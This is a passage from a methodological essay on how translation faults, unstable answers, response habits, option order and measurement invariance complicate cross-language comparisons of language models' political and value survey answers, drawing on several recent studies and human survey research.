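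Gurgurov and colleagues argue that the differences are too large to be random and suggest that they reflect ideology. But translation errors also cause non-random differences, and they later name the phrasing of translations as a possible cause. They also found more pairs with significant differences in larger models, which they took to mean that larger models have more finely differentiated political positions in each language. Yet the larger Aya model's scores were closer together across languages than the smaller one's. When a model answers more consistently, small, constant differences are easier to detect, including those introduced by translation.

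### Translation faults in other tests

Tests of maths or general knowledge have an answer key, so researchers can find translation errors that would go unnoticed in a questionnaire about values. Peter and colleagues at Google examined 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% in English and 80% in French. Other models also did poorly in French, so the researchers suspected a problem with the test.

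The program that marked the answers assumed English number formatting, so it read the French "2.000" as 2 instead of 2,000. Correcting this raised GPT-5's French score by 10 percentage points. Some of the questions were also wrong or ambiguous. The German translation, for example, left out the "not" in "how many girls are not in the girl scout" and turned "5 less" into "5 times less". Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points in French, and the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

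The repair may have made the gap look a little too small. When most strong models failed a translated question, the team retranslated it and tested the models again. If they still failed, the team tried another translation or rewrote the original. This process favours versions that are easy for models, and it misses errors when models can still guess the right answer. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models solved it anyway, so the team found the mistake only by reading the text.

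Questions about values have no correct answer that would expose a translation error. If a translator drops the "not" from a maths problem, the model's answer is wrong and somebody may investigate. If the same thing happens in the German version of a statement about immigration, the model appears to hold the opposite opinion in German, and researchers could mistake the error for a real difference between languages.

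Such faults are common in machine translation. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied well-known tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases they analysed. That figure is rough, because GPT-5.2's error annotations matched those of professional linguists only moderately well. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error, after allowing for how well they did on the English original and for flaws in the English itself. One error turned a moral question into a factual one by translating the answer option "Wrong", in the sense of immoral, into French as *Faux*, which means "false".

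Thellmann and colleagues estimated what the models would have scored without the translation errors, and the ranking hardly changed. This is reassuring for tests with right answers, where a garbled question tends to lower every model's score, but it is little reassurance for political questionnaires. There, a garbled statement can push one model left and another right, and the distances between models may be smaller than the effect of a single answer.

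National AI safety institutes had the same difficulties when testing whether models refuse harmful requests. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint exercise in ten languages, for which the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. Other prompts were translated well but no longer tested what they were supposed to. One concerned infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse.

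Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should ideally rewrite each prompt for the culture concerned, though they concede that this makes it difficult to keep the prompts equivalent. They also report that real differences in content, rather than inconsistency among the human raters, explain over 80% of the cases in which a model's answer was acceptable in one language and unacceptable in English. This figure does not rule out translation as a cause of those differences. People who know the language remain hard to replace in this work. In an exercise described in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human experts reviewed them and found discrepancies.

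Some translation faults change the tone or grammar of a text but not its facts or argument. For *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, an author fluent in French noticed that the draft translations had lost the conversational tone of the English. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that if software translates a question and its answer options separately, the grammatical gender of a word in the question may match only one option and give the answer away. In a values questionnaire, the same mismatch could make one option read more naturally than the others, so a language model, which picks likely words, may favour it.

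### Separating the translation from the language

Most studies still use one translation per language. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which examines whether models stay politically neutral in different languages, acknowledges that its estimate of the language effect includes the effect of the particular wording, and that its design cannot separate the two. The study includes a careful audit of its 1,770 translated texts. The auditing software came from different model families than the translation software, so that the two would be less likely to share blind spots, and it included two independent back-translation systems. The model that judged equivalence gave 88.9% of the texts its top score. Such an audit can limit the number of bad translations, but it cannot show how much the models' answers would change with a different good translation.

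*Clash of Languages* leaves that question open. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which studies moral judgements in English and Chinese, argues that translation is too small a factor to explain its results. Two bilingual reviewers approved a sample of the translations, and the set of questions whose translations scored as closer to the originals produced the larger differences in behaviour. That is evidence against translation error as the cause if the similarity score detects the relevant changes in meaning. The score compares numerical summaries of the two texts, and a change from "should" to "must" may hardly affect it. The paper also argues that a uniform translation effect can't explain why models reacted differently to the change of language. But models may interpret an ambiguous sentence in different ways, so its effect may not be uniform.

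A better design would use several good translations per language. Four translators could each translate the English questionnaire without seeing the others' work. The researcher would then give each version to the model, rather than merging them into a single text as a TRAPD team does, because the study needs to measure the differences between them. Where several countries share a language, their official survey versions could save some of this work, though their translators may have consulted each other.

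Other bilinguals would then compare every version with the English, without knowing who wrote it or how any model answered, and mark changes in meaning or strength. The researcher should decide beforehand how to handle the marked items, for example by reporting results with and without them. Writers in each language, including English, would also write paraphrases by hand, and the same bilinguals would check them. This avoids the main weakness of the round trip through German, where the answers may change because the question changed. The model would answer all the versions many times, in random order and within the same few days.

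The gap between languages can then be judged against the spread of scores within a language. Suppose equally good wordings in one language give economic scores with a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible given the results of the English rewording. Even if language has no effect, the gap between one English and one Spanish version has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.4, so a gap of up to 2.8 would be unremarkable. With four versions in each language, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.7, so anything above 1.4 would stand out. GPT-3.5's Spanish shift of 2.1 would therefore stand out as a gap between averages of four versions, but not as a gap between single versions.

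All translators start from the same English words, so adding more of them will not solve the problem of "social security". Writing half of the statements in Spanish first and translating those into English would help. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* uses a similar approach, with moral questions translated in both directions between English and Chinese. If a model is further right in Spanish on the statements that began in English but further left on those that began in Spanish, the likely cause is a loss of meaning in translation. If it is further right on both halves, concepts peculiar to English are a much less likely explanation.

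## Unstable answers, answer format and weaker language ability

Even if the English and German wordings are equally good, a model could agree in English that work is a duty towards society and disagree in German without expressing a different value. Its answers may vary so much within each language that these two differed by chance. It may have a habit, such as answering "no" or choosing the last option, that is stronger in one language. Or it may understand German less well than English.

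### Answers that vary within one language

An answer is unstable if it changes while the language stays the same, either between runs or after a change to the prompt that should not matter. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both kinds of change. They gave twelve models ten survey questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. They first asked each question ten times with the same prompt, then varied the instructions without changing the question. The 30 versions of the instructions differed in tone and in how they described the respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person").

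For each model and question, they added the spread from repetition to the spread from rewording and divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models that the questions were meant to reveal. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Adding the two spreads overstates the noise somewhat if they are independent. Still, a change of tone alone moved one small model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

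Tone matters when comparing languages because translation can change it. English instructions address the model as "you", but a German translator has to choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*. Choosing *Sie* may change the tone as well as the language. Nguyen and Ahmad did not compare languages, so their figures do not measure this effect.

### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of an item's content. The best known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Others are favouring the ends of the scale or favouring its middle. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, measures these last two by counting answers at the ends and in the middle. It measures acquiescence by averaging the answers to items that point in opposite directions, because someone who agrees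 with both a statement and its opposite is probably not responding to the content.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) use the same idea to separate a habit from an opinion. They assume that an opinion moves the answers to two opposite items in opposite directions, while a habit moves both in the same direction. Half the difference between the two answers then measures the opinion, and their average minus the scale's midpoint measures the habit.

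Here is an invented example with the item about work and an opposite, on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

| | "Work is a duty towards society" | "Nobody owes society any work" | Opinion | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 3 | 3 + (4 − 3)/2 = 3.5 | (4 + 3)/2 − 3 = +0.5 |
| German | 2 | 1 | 3 + (2 − 1)/2 = 3.5 | (2 + 1)/2 − 3 = −1.5 |

The model agrees with the first statement in English and disagrees with it in German, but by this measure its opinion is the same in both languages. The difference comes from a stronger tendency to disagree in German. A researcher who used only the first statement would have reported a contradiction. However, the method works only if the statements are true opposites. Someone who thinks people owe their work to their family, not to society, could reject the first statement because of its content.

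Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models. Habits of this kind accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. The habits were weaker in more capable models but still present. The questionnaire measured personality, not values, and the study did not compare languages.

There is some evidence that such habits differ between languages. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options ("valid" or "void") and then as yes/no questions ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, all five models chose the negative answer more often after the change, by 31% to 203%. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.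 GPT-4o, for example, gave the negative answer 70% more often in English after the change, but 24% less often in German.

If GPT-4o did the same with the item about work, it would seem to reject the duty to work more often in English than in German, regardless of the value it expressed. But Braun's English results come from seven tasks and the German ones from one task about consumer contracts, so the difference in tasks may explain the contrast.

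### The order of the options

A model may also favour an option because of its place in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions in four-option general-knowledge questions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between its best and worst positions. In Chinese the difference was 20.8 points, and in Spanish, Arabic and Japanese it was between 4.1 and 6 points.

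The Chinese result may be specific to that model. DeepSeek V4 stayed between 1.5 and 3.4 points in all five languages, and *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), which also covers five languages, found that position effects depend mainly on the model and only slightly on the language. Li and colleagues also found that models that reason at length before answering are nearly unaffected by position. The order of the options may matter more for questions about values because, unlike all of the questions in these tests, they have no correct answer.

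Researchers need to vary the order of the answer options within each language and average the results, because using the same order in both languages does not remove the effect of order. Suppose a model leans neither way on a question about work in either language, but tends to pick the last option in German. If "disagree strongly" always comes last, the model will disagree in German and not in English.

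### Measuring how much the language matters

Labat and colleagues varied both the order of the options and the language to compare their effects. They wanted to know whether multilingual models give the same answer in every language (the polyglot hypothesis) or answers that depend on the language (the multitude hypothesis).

Labat and colleagues took their questions from the European Values Study, using the survey's own human translations into Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. An existing collection of these questionnaires paired some English questions with the wrong translation or with none, so they matched the texts again and released 142 questions. They tested the 24 with five answer options. Fifteen are statements to agree or disagree with, and nine ask how concerned the respondent is about the living conditions of groups such as neighbours, immigrants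 or elderly people.

They put the five options in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line. Across eight languages, this made 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 prompts per item. They recorded the model's most probable option label as its answer. This method is quick, and it is repeatable because it involves no random sampling, but the most probable label does not always match what a model would write if it answered freely.

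To analyse the results, they used two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If a model gives each answer with probability p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the unit is the bit. A model that always agrees has an entropy of 0. One that agrees half the time and disagrees half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. With three equally common answers, the entropy is about 1.58 bits.

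Mutual information measures how much more predictable the answer becomes once we know something else, such as the language. For language, it is the entropy of all answers pooled across languages minus the average entropy within each language. The table shows four invented models that answer an item equally often in English and German.

| Agree/disagree in English | Agree/disagree in German | Entropy of all answers | Average entropy within a language | Mutual information |
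|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first and last models have the same total entropy, but the first has no consistent answer in either language, while the last gives consistent but opposite answers in the two languages. The second model's mutual information is above zero even though it has no consistent answer in German, so a model that is only less stable in one language can look sensitive to language. It therefore helps to check the most common answer in each language as well.

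### Twenty-four survey items in eight languages

Labat and colleagues first gave ten of the items to more than thirty open models and kept those whose most common answer made up over 40% of all answers on average. Random answers would give 20%. Only seven models, all trained to follow instructions, passed and received the other 14 items. In every rejected model, the answer depended more on the order of the options than on the language. The most extreme was the base version of Gemma 2 27B, where order had a mutual information of 1.2 bits with the answer and language had 0.004. A researcher who asked that model each question once, with the options in a different order in each language, would have found many apparent cultural differences that were due to the order.

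For the seven remaining models, Labat and colleagues combined the five options into agree, neutral and disagree, and compared the effects of language and order. They conclude that language is the most informative of the factors they varied. In raw mutual information, this holds for only three of the seven models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, the mutual information is 0.187 bits for language and 0.211 for order. Language ranks first in all seven models only after normalisation, which divides twice the mutual information by the sum of the entropies of the answers and the variable.

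Normalising considerably favours language over order. Eight equally common languages have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while 120 equally common orders have an entropy of log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. If language and order each have a mutual information of 0.25 bits with answers whose entropy is 1 bit, language scores 0.5/(1 + 3) = 0.125 and order scores 0.5/(1 + 6.9) = 0.063, about half as much.

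Normalising makes sense because each order has only 48 answers while each language has 720, and small groups differ more by chance. A rough standard correction, which treats all the answers as independent, would lower the figures for order by about 0.03 bits and barely change those for language. The two would then be about equal in the four models where order had the higher figure. So language matters to these models about as much as the order of the options, which should not matter.

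Items varied widely around this average. Language was most informative for the statement that people need a job to develop their talents fully (0.56 bits), which Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed with in seven languages and mostly disagreed with in the eighth. It was next most informative for the statements about the duty of adult children to care for sick parents (0.43), putting work before spare time (0.39) and the duty to have children (0.38). Language was least informative for the statement that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce (0.12). All seven models mostly disagreed with it in all eight languages.

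Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain this pattern, because it teaches models to reject discrimination in every language but gives them no fixed view of family duties. The item about giving one's own nationals priority over immigrants for scarce jobs fits this explanation less well. That item also favours one group over another, yet Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed with it in seven languages, while the largest Qwen model mostly disagreed in seven.

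The figure for men's right to a job is low partly because the answers varied little, which limited how much variation language could explain. The average entropy for that item was 0.32 bits, and language accounted for about 38% of it. For the statement about talents, language accounted for about 43% (0.56 of 1.31 bits).

"Work is a duty towards society" was an average item, at 0.25 bits. Across the 56 combinations of seven models and eight languages, the most common answer was "agree" in 45, neutral in 11 and "disagree" in none. The German disagreement in the running example is therefore not typical of these models, though a researcher who ran a single prompt could easily have come across it.

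The experiment uses one wording per language, so its figures for the effect of language include any effect of the translation. In a few items, the country also changes. The English version asks about elderly people in Great Britain, and the other versions ask about those in other countries.

### A study that found few differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, came closer to the polyglot hypothesis. They used 239 statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish from European voting advice websites, which compare users' views with political parties' positions. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. They combined these versions with twelve versions of the instructions, half of which reversed the order of the answers, and collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations.

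The study began with 15 models and six tests of robustness. For example, a model's position had to be clear over the 30 answers, stay the same under paraphrasing and when the order of answers was reversed, and reverse when the statement was reversed. A model that agrees with everything fails that last requirement. Six models passed at least half of the tests on average: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5. On the overall scale from left to right, none of the other languages differed significantly from English. There were a few differences on single issues. The models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English, and some of them also varied between languages on the welfare state.

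Similar answers across languages do not prove that a model has one set of opinions for all of them, because separate sets could happen to agree. Weeber and colleagues therefore changed models' opinions in English and checked whether their opinions in other languages changed too. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The statements came from English-language party manifestos. They trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of both Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, always preferring the left-wing answer for the left-wing version and the right-wing answer for the right-wing version.

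The training shifted the answers in all five languages by similar amounts. The right-wing Llama model's answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages, but there was little other sign of divergence. Developers who train a model in English can therefore change the political answers that German or Italian users receive. This result is weaker evidence about the models before training, since strong training could carry over to other languages even if the models' earlier opinions were separate in each language.

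### Whether screening explains the contrast

Weeber and colleagues dropped nine of their 15 models because the models' answers were unstable. If other studies kept such models, the large differences they found might be mostly noise. The rejected models in Labat and colleagues' experiment show that this can happen.

But GPT-3.5 passed the screening and showed few differences here, while on the Political Compass its answers shifted more between languages than those of any other model Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 8B passed both Weeber and colleagues' screening and Labat and colleagues', and its answers in Labat and colleagues' data still depended on language, at 0.26 bits. Labat and colleagues' screening also made such differences harder to find, because they counted the most common answer across all languages together. A model with a firm answer in each language could fail if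 its answers across languages were split evenly between agree, neutral and disagree.

Averaging better explains why the two studies' results differ. Weeber and colleagues report positions averaged over many statements, so a shift to the left on one statement can cancel a shift to the right on another. Labat and colleagues avoid this by calculating the effect of language for each item before averaging. The studies also use different items. Labat and colleagues found the largest effects on work and family duties, which are not among the eight policy issues that Weeber and colleagues studied.

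The studies also test for significance differently. Weeber and colleagues compared the gap between languages with the variation between statements, which is large because a model's answers may favour one welfare policy and oppose another. Their test for each model also treated the statements in each language as independent samples, although they are translations of the same statements, which makes a small but consistent shift hard to detect. Gurgurov and colleagues, who found many significant differences in 14 languages, compared the gap with the variation between 11 paraphrased prompts for each statement. That variation is likely to be much smaller, so the same gap could be significant in one study and not in the other.

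Weeber and colleagues could test the effect of screening directly by reporting the differences between languages for the nine models they dropped. If those differences shrink as the average includes more wordings, they were noise.

### Separating language ability from local knowledge

Weaker comprehension could also produce the German disagreement. A model that misreads the sentence may answer a different question or fall back on a habit such as choosing the last option. The problem is probably smaller in newer models. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) gave general-knowledge questions in 20 languages to eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger and more accurate models gave more similar answers across languages, even after a correction for accuracy. The correction matters because a model that is right 95% of the time in each of two languages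 must give the same answer in both to at least 90% of the questions. Answers were less consistent in the humanities than in science and mathematics, so ability may not fully explain the differences between languages.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separate a model's command of a language from its access to local knowledge through that language. They tested about 80 models in 13 places, each with its own language, using a set of general questions and a set about the place itself, such as its history, law or customs. The models answered both sets in English and in the local language.

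On the general questions, any gap between the languages should come from language ability. On the local questions, the gap also reflects how easily the model can access local knowledge in each language. Subtracting the general gap from the local gap leaves the part due to access. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The two sets are not equally difficult, so percentages of correct answers would not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a Rasch model, which estimates ability and difficulty on one scale. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

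log(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty.

They assume that translation does not change a question's difficulty, so any difference between languages counts as a difference in ability. For Chinese, the average gap was −0.44 on general questions and +0.48 on local ones. The table converts these gaps into percentages for questions a model would answer correctly 70% of the time in English.

| | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Gap in ability |
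|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 70% | 60% | −0.44 |
| Questions about China | 70% | 79% | +0.48 |

The difference between the gaps is 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92 in favour of Chinese. The second row alone understates this advantage, because the models' weaker Chinese offsets part of it. In Telugu and Nepali, weaker language ability offsets all of it. With the average gaps for those two languages, a score of 70% in English falls to 41% on general questions and 64% on local ones. The loss is much smaller on local questions, so the corrected difference is 0.95 in favour of the local language. The corrected difference was positive in 98% of all combinations of model and place.

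Translation could account for part of this. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the local questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the local ones, and both effects increase the apparent advantage of the local language. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions and removed the poor ones, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

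The method cannot be applied directly to questions about values. Weak German makes a model get more facts wrong, but it does not shift its opinions about work in a predictable direction, so researchers cannot subtract the effect. They can instead test comprehension separately. Before asking in German whether work is a duty towards society, they could describe someone who is able to work but chooses not to, and ask whether a person who believes in such a duty would approve. If a model answers this correctly in English but not in German, its German answer to the original question is poor evidence of a different value.

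## Measurement invariance: when scores from two languages can be compared

A comprehension test can show that a model or person understands a question in German, but not that the question measures the same thing as the English one. In the earlier invented example, the item about a duty to work measured work ethic in English and views on welfare policy in German, even though someone could understand both versions perfectly. Psychologists look for this problem by asking several questions about one construct and checking whether the answers relate to it in the same way in each language.

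Measurement invariance holds when respondents with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of answers in both languages. Zhang and colleagues relied on a version of it when they assumed that translating a knowledge question does not change its difficulty. Surveys of people's values often fail the strictest tests of invariance, and researchers disagree about what the failures mean.

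### How a construct turns into an answer

Nobody can observe traditionalism directly, so researchers infer it from answers. The usual model is

answer = intercept + loading × construct level + error.

The intercept is the average answer of people whose construct level is zero. The loading is how much the average answer rises when the level rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects this one answer, such as a slip or a passing mood. A construct has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set zero at one group's average and use that group's standard deviation as the unit.

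Suppose four statements measure traditionalism on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and each has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of 0.8. English speakers at level 1.0, one standard deviation more traditional than the average English speaker, will average 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.8 on each. Now suppose the German version of one statement is a little milder, so people agree with it more readily and its intercept is 2.6. German speakers at level 1.0 will average 3.4 on it. A researcher who compares only this statement will find a gap of 0.6 points, although the two groups are equally traditional.

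Averaging over the four statements reduces the error. The German average is (3.4 + 2.8 + 2.8 + 2.8)/4 = 2.95, only 0.15 above the English one. That is equivalent to 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19 standard deviations of traditionalism. But a larger sample won't reduce this bias, because the bias raises everyone's score.

The loading can differ too. A low loading means that the answer depends only weakly on the construct, as when a statement about work mostly measures opinions on welfare. The table shows what happens if the German statement has an intercept of 2.6 and a loading of 0.4.

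| Level of traditionalism | English answer | German answer | German minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | −0.6 |

Below level 1.5, German speakers look more traditional than equally traditional English speakers, and above it they look less traditional. If only the intercepts differed, a researcher could correct for this by subtracting 0.6 from every German answer, but no single correction works when the loadings differ.

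### Three levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) describes them for the European Social Survey's questions on values.

Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same constructs in every group, though the loadings may differ. Without it, the groups have no common construct to compare. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, for example whether traditionalism rises with age more steeply among German speakers than among English speakers. They can't yet compare averages, because the intercepts may differ. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means that both the loadings and the intercepts are equal. The full definition requires identical distributions, so the errors must also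 have the same spread, but comparing averages doesn't require this.

The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Software estimates the loadings, intercepts and construct levels that best reproduce the average answers and the way answers to different items vary together. It first fits a model in which each language has its own loadings and intercepts, then one that requires equal loadings across languages, and finally one that requires equal intercepts as well. These models are nested, meaning that each adds restrictions to the previous one, so a stricter model can never fit the data better, and researchers look at how much worse it fits.

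Chi-square, the classic measure of misfit, grows with sample size, and in a survey of 40,000 people it makes trivial differences look significant. Many researchers therefore rely on the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and many researchers accept values above 0.90. A common rule of thumb is to reject a stricter model if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01. These cut-offs are conventions, so there is little difference in meaning between results just above and just below them.

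### Finding the item that misbehaves

A researcher doesn't have to discard a whole scale if only one of its four statements works differently across languages. Under partial invariance, some items have different loadings or intercepts in each language, and the rest are held equal so that scores can be compared. Usually at least two items per construct must be equal. In the example, the researcher would estimate a separate German intercept for the mild statement, and a comparison based on the other three would correctly show that the groups are equally traditional.

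Researchers often use modification indices to find the item. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, describes such an index as the expected fall in chi-square if the software stops forcing one loading or intercept to be equal across languages. The researcher frees the parameter with the largest index, refits the model and repeats until the fit is acceptable. This procedure can fit chance patterns in the sample, and checking the result on new data can reduce that risk.

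Cheung also lists the alignment method of Asparouhov and Muthén, which suits comparisons of many groups. It estimates construct levels that leave most items with tiny differences between groups and a few with large ones, rather than requiring exact equality. The researcher can then see which items differ most. Other approximate methods let every loading and intercept differ slightly, within a range the researcher sets beforehand.

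All these methods need enough sound items to establish how much the groups really differ. Suppose German speakers score 0.6 higher on two of the four statements and the same on the other two. The groups may be equally traditional, with the first two statements too mild in German, or German speakers may be more traditional, with the last two too strong in German. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and choosing between them requires reading the statements.

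Test developers approach the same problem one item at a time by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when people in two groups have the same level of the construct but tend to answer an item differently. They match people on their total score or estimated level and then compare answers to the item. Suppose that among people with a mid-range traditionalism score, 40% of English speakers and 60% of German speakers agree with a statement. The odds of agreeing are 0.4/0.6 in English and 0.6/0.4 in German, so the German odds are 2.25 times as high. If the ratio is similar at every level of traditionalism, the likely cause is a difference in intercepts. If it changes with the level, the loadings probably differ. Without matching, a higher rate of agreement in German could simply mean that German speakers are more traditional.

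In *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a questionnaire in Russian and English. They asked 2,617 users of a dating platform seven questions about AI agents that chat with potential partners on a user's behalf. For each question, they tested whether the model fitted better if the English form had its own parameters. Two questions stood out, one about how users would react if somebody else's agent replied to them and the other about letting two agents talk before the humans join in. Allowing the parameters for both questions to differ between languages hardly changed the estimates for the other five.

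The result shows how hard it is to identify why an item was flagged. The question about agents talking first also worked differently for men and women. Men made up about 84% of the English form's respondents and 63% of the Russian form's, so some of the apparent language effect may be due to gender. The test didn't flag a question about a group chat between humans and agents, even though the Russian form offered the answer "strange and frightening" and the English form didn't. The researchers had given that answer the same code as the next most negative one, which may have hidden the problem. Only 232 people used the English form, so the test could also have missed small faults.

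### A bias that passes the test

The tests compare items with each other, so they can detect a shift in one statement relative to the rest, but not a shift of the same size in all of them. The table continues the example with four statements, each with a loading of 0.8.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, level 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
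| German, level 1.0, one intercept higher by 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| German, level 1.0, all intercepts higher by 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| German, level 1.75, same intercepts as English | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The last two rows are identical because a bias of 0.6 in every German intercept produces the same data as a real difference of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations in traditionalism. The scale would pass the test for scalar invariance, and the researcher would report that German speakers are much more traditional.

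This follows from the arithmetic, so a larger sample can't fix it. Four statements give four gaps between the languages. The software uses them to estimate one unknown, the difference in the construct, and can only test whether the four gaps are consistent. Any shift common to all four becomes part of the estimated difference.

A mistranslated answer label can cause such a shared bias, and so can a habit of agreeing that is stronger in one language, whether in people or in a language model. The bias is undetectable only if it shifts each answer in proportion to the item's loading. Suppose two of the statements had loadings of 0.4. A shift of 0.6 would then imply a difference of 1.5 standard deviations on those two statements and 0.75 on the others, and a large enough sample would make the mismatch detectable. Reversed statements, which Meyer and colleagues used to separate habits from opinions,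 help more. These statements have negative loadings, so a real difference of 0.75 would lower the German answers to them by 0.6, while a habit of agreeing would raise them.

### How surveys of human values fare

The European Social Survey measures values with 21 short portraits, such as one of a man who follows the customs of his religion or family. Respondents say how much each person is like them by choosing one of six labels, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The portraits are based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict.

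Davidov and colleagues tested the portraits on 39,596 people in 20 countries. With two portraits for most values, they couldn't tell all ten values apart in any country. They merged three pairs of neighbouring values, which left seven, and let four portraits count towards a second value. This model had a CFI of 0.91, just above the usual threshold. The CFI was still 0.91 with loadings held equal across countries, but fell to 0.82 with intercepts held equal too. Another index still showed a good fit with equal intercepts, but by most measures the model clearly failed. Researchers can therefore use the survey to compare how values relate to age or political attitudes in these countries, but not to rank the 20 countries by how traditional they are.

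Comparisons of fewer countries can still work. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues reached an acceptable fit by letting five intercepts differ. One was for the portrait of someone who is loyal to friends. The wording for loyalty also went wrong in the Spanish version of the European Values Study, but a differing intercept doesn't show whether the wording is at fault here. With this adjustment, the Spanish scored 0.91 points higher than the Danes on security, 0.42 on power and achievement, 0.12 on universalism and benevolence, and 0.10 on conformity and tradition. The Danes scored 0.40 higher on hedonism and 0.11 on self-direction, and the two scored the same on stimulation.

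All the portraits share the same six labels, so a difference in how the labels were translated could shift all these figures. If the Spanish labels were slightly milder, Spain would score higher on everything. It doesn't, so labels can't explain the whole pattern. But averaged over the seven values, Spain leads by about 0.15. If that average came entirely from the labels, correcting for it would put Denmark slightly ahead on the two values where Spain's lead is smallest, while Spain would still lead by about 0.76 on security. The Spanish may really attach more importance to values in general, and we can't tell from these data whether they do.

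Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, examined how much of the problem comes from language. They used two later rounds of the survey, with about 17,000 respondents each, from ten countries or parts of countries that answered in English, French, German or Dutch. Requiring equal loadings across all ten lowered the CFI by 0.013, which was slightly too much, but allowing some loadings to differ restored an acceptable fit. Requiring equal intercepts worsened the fit more. Even with only two equal intercepts per value, the CFI was about 0.05 lower than for the model with partly equal loadings.

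They then compared 30 pairs of countries with different languages and 16 pairs with the same language, and counted the values for which even partial scalar invariance failed.

| Values that failed | Different languages | Same language |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 73% | 50% |
| At least two | 33% | 13% |
| At least three | 20% | 0% |

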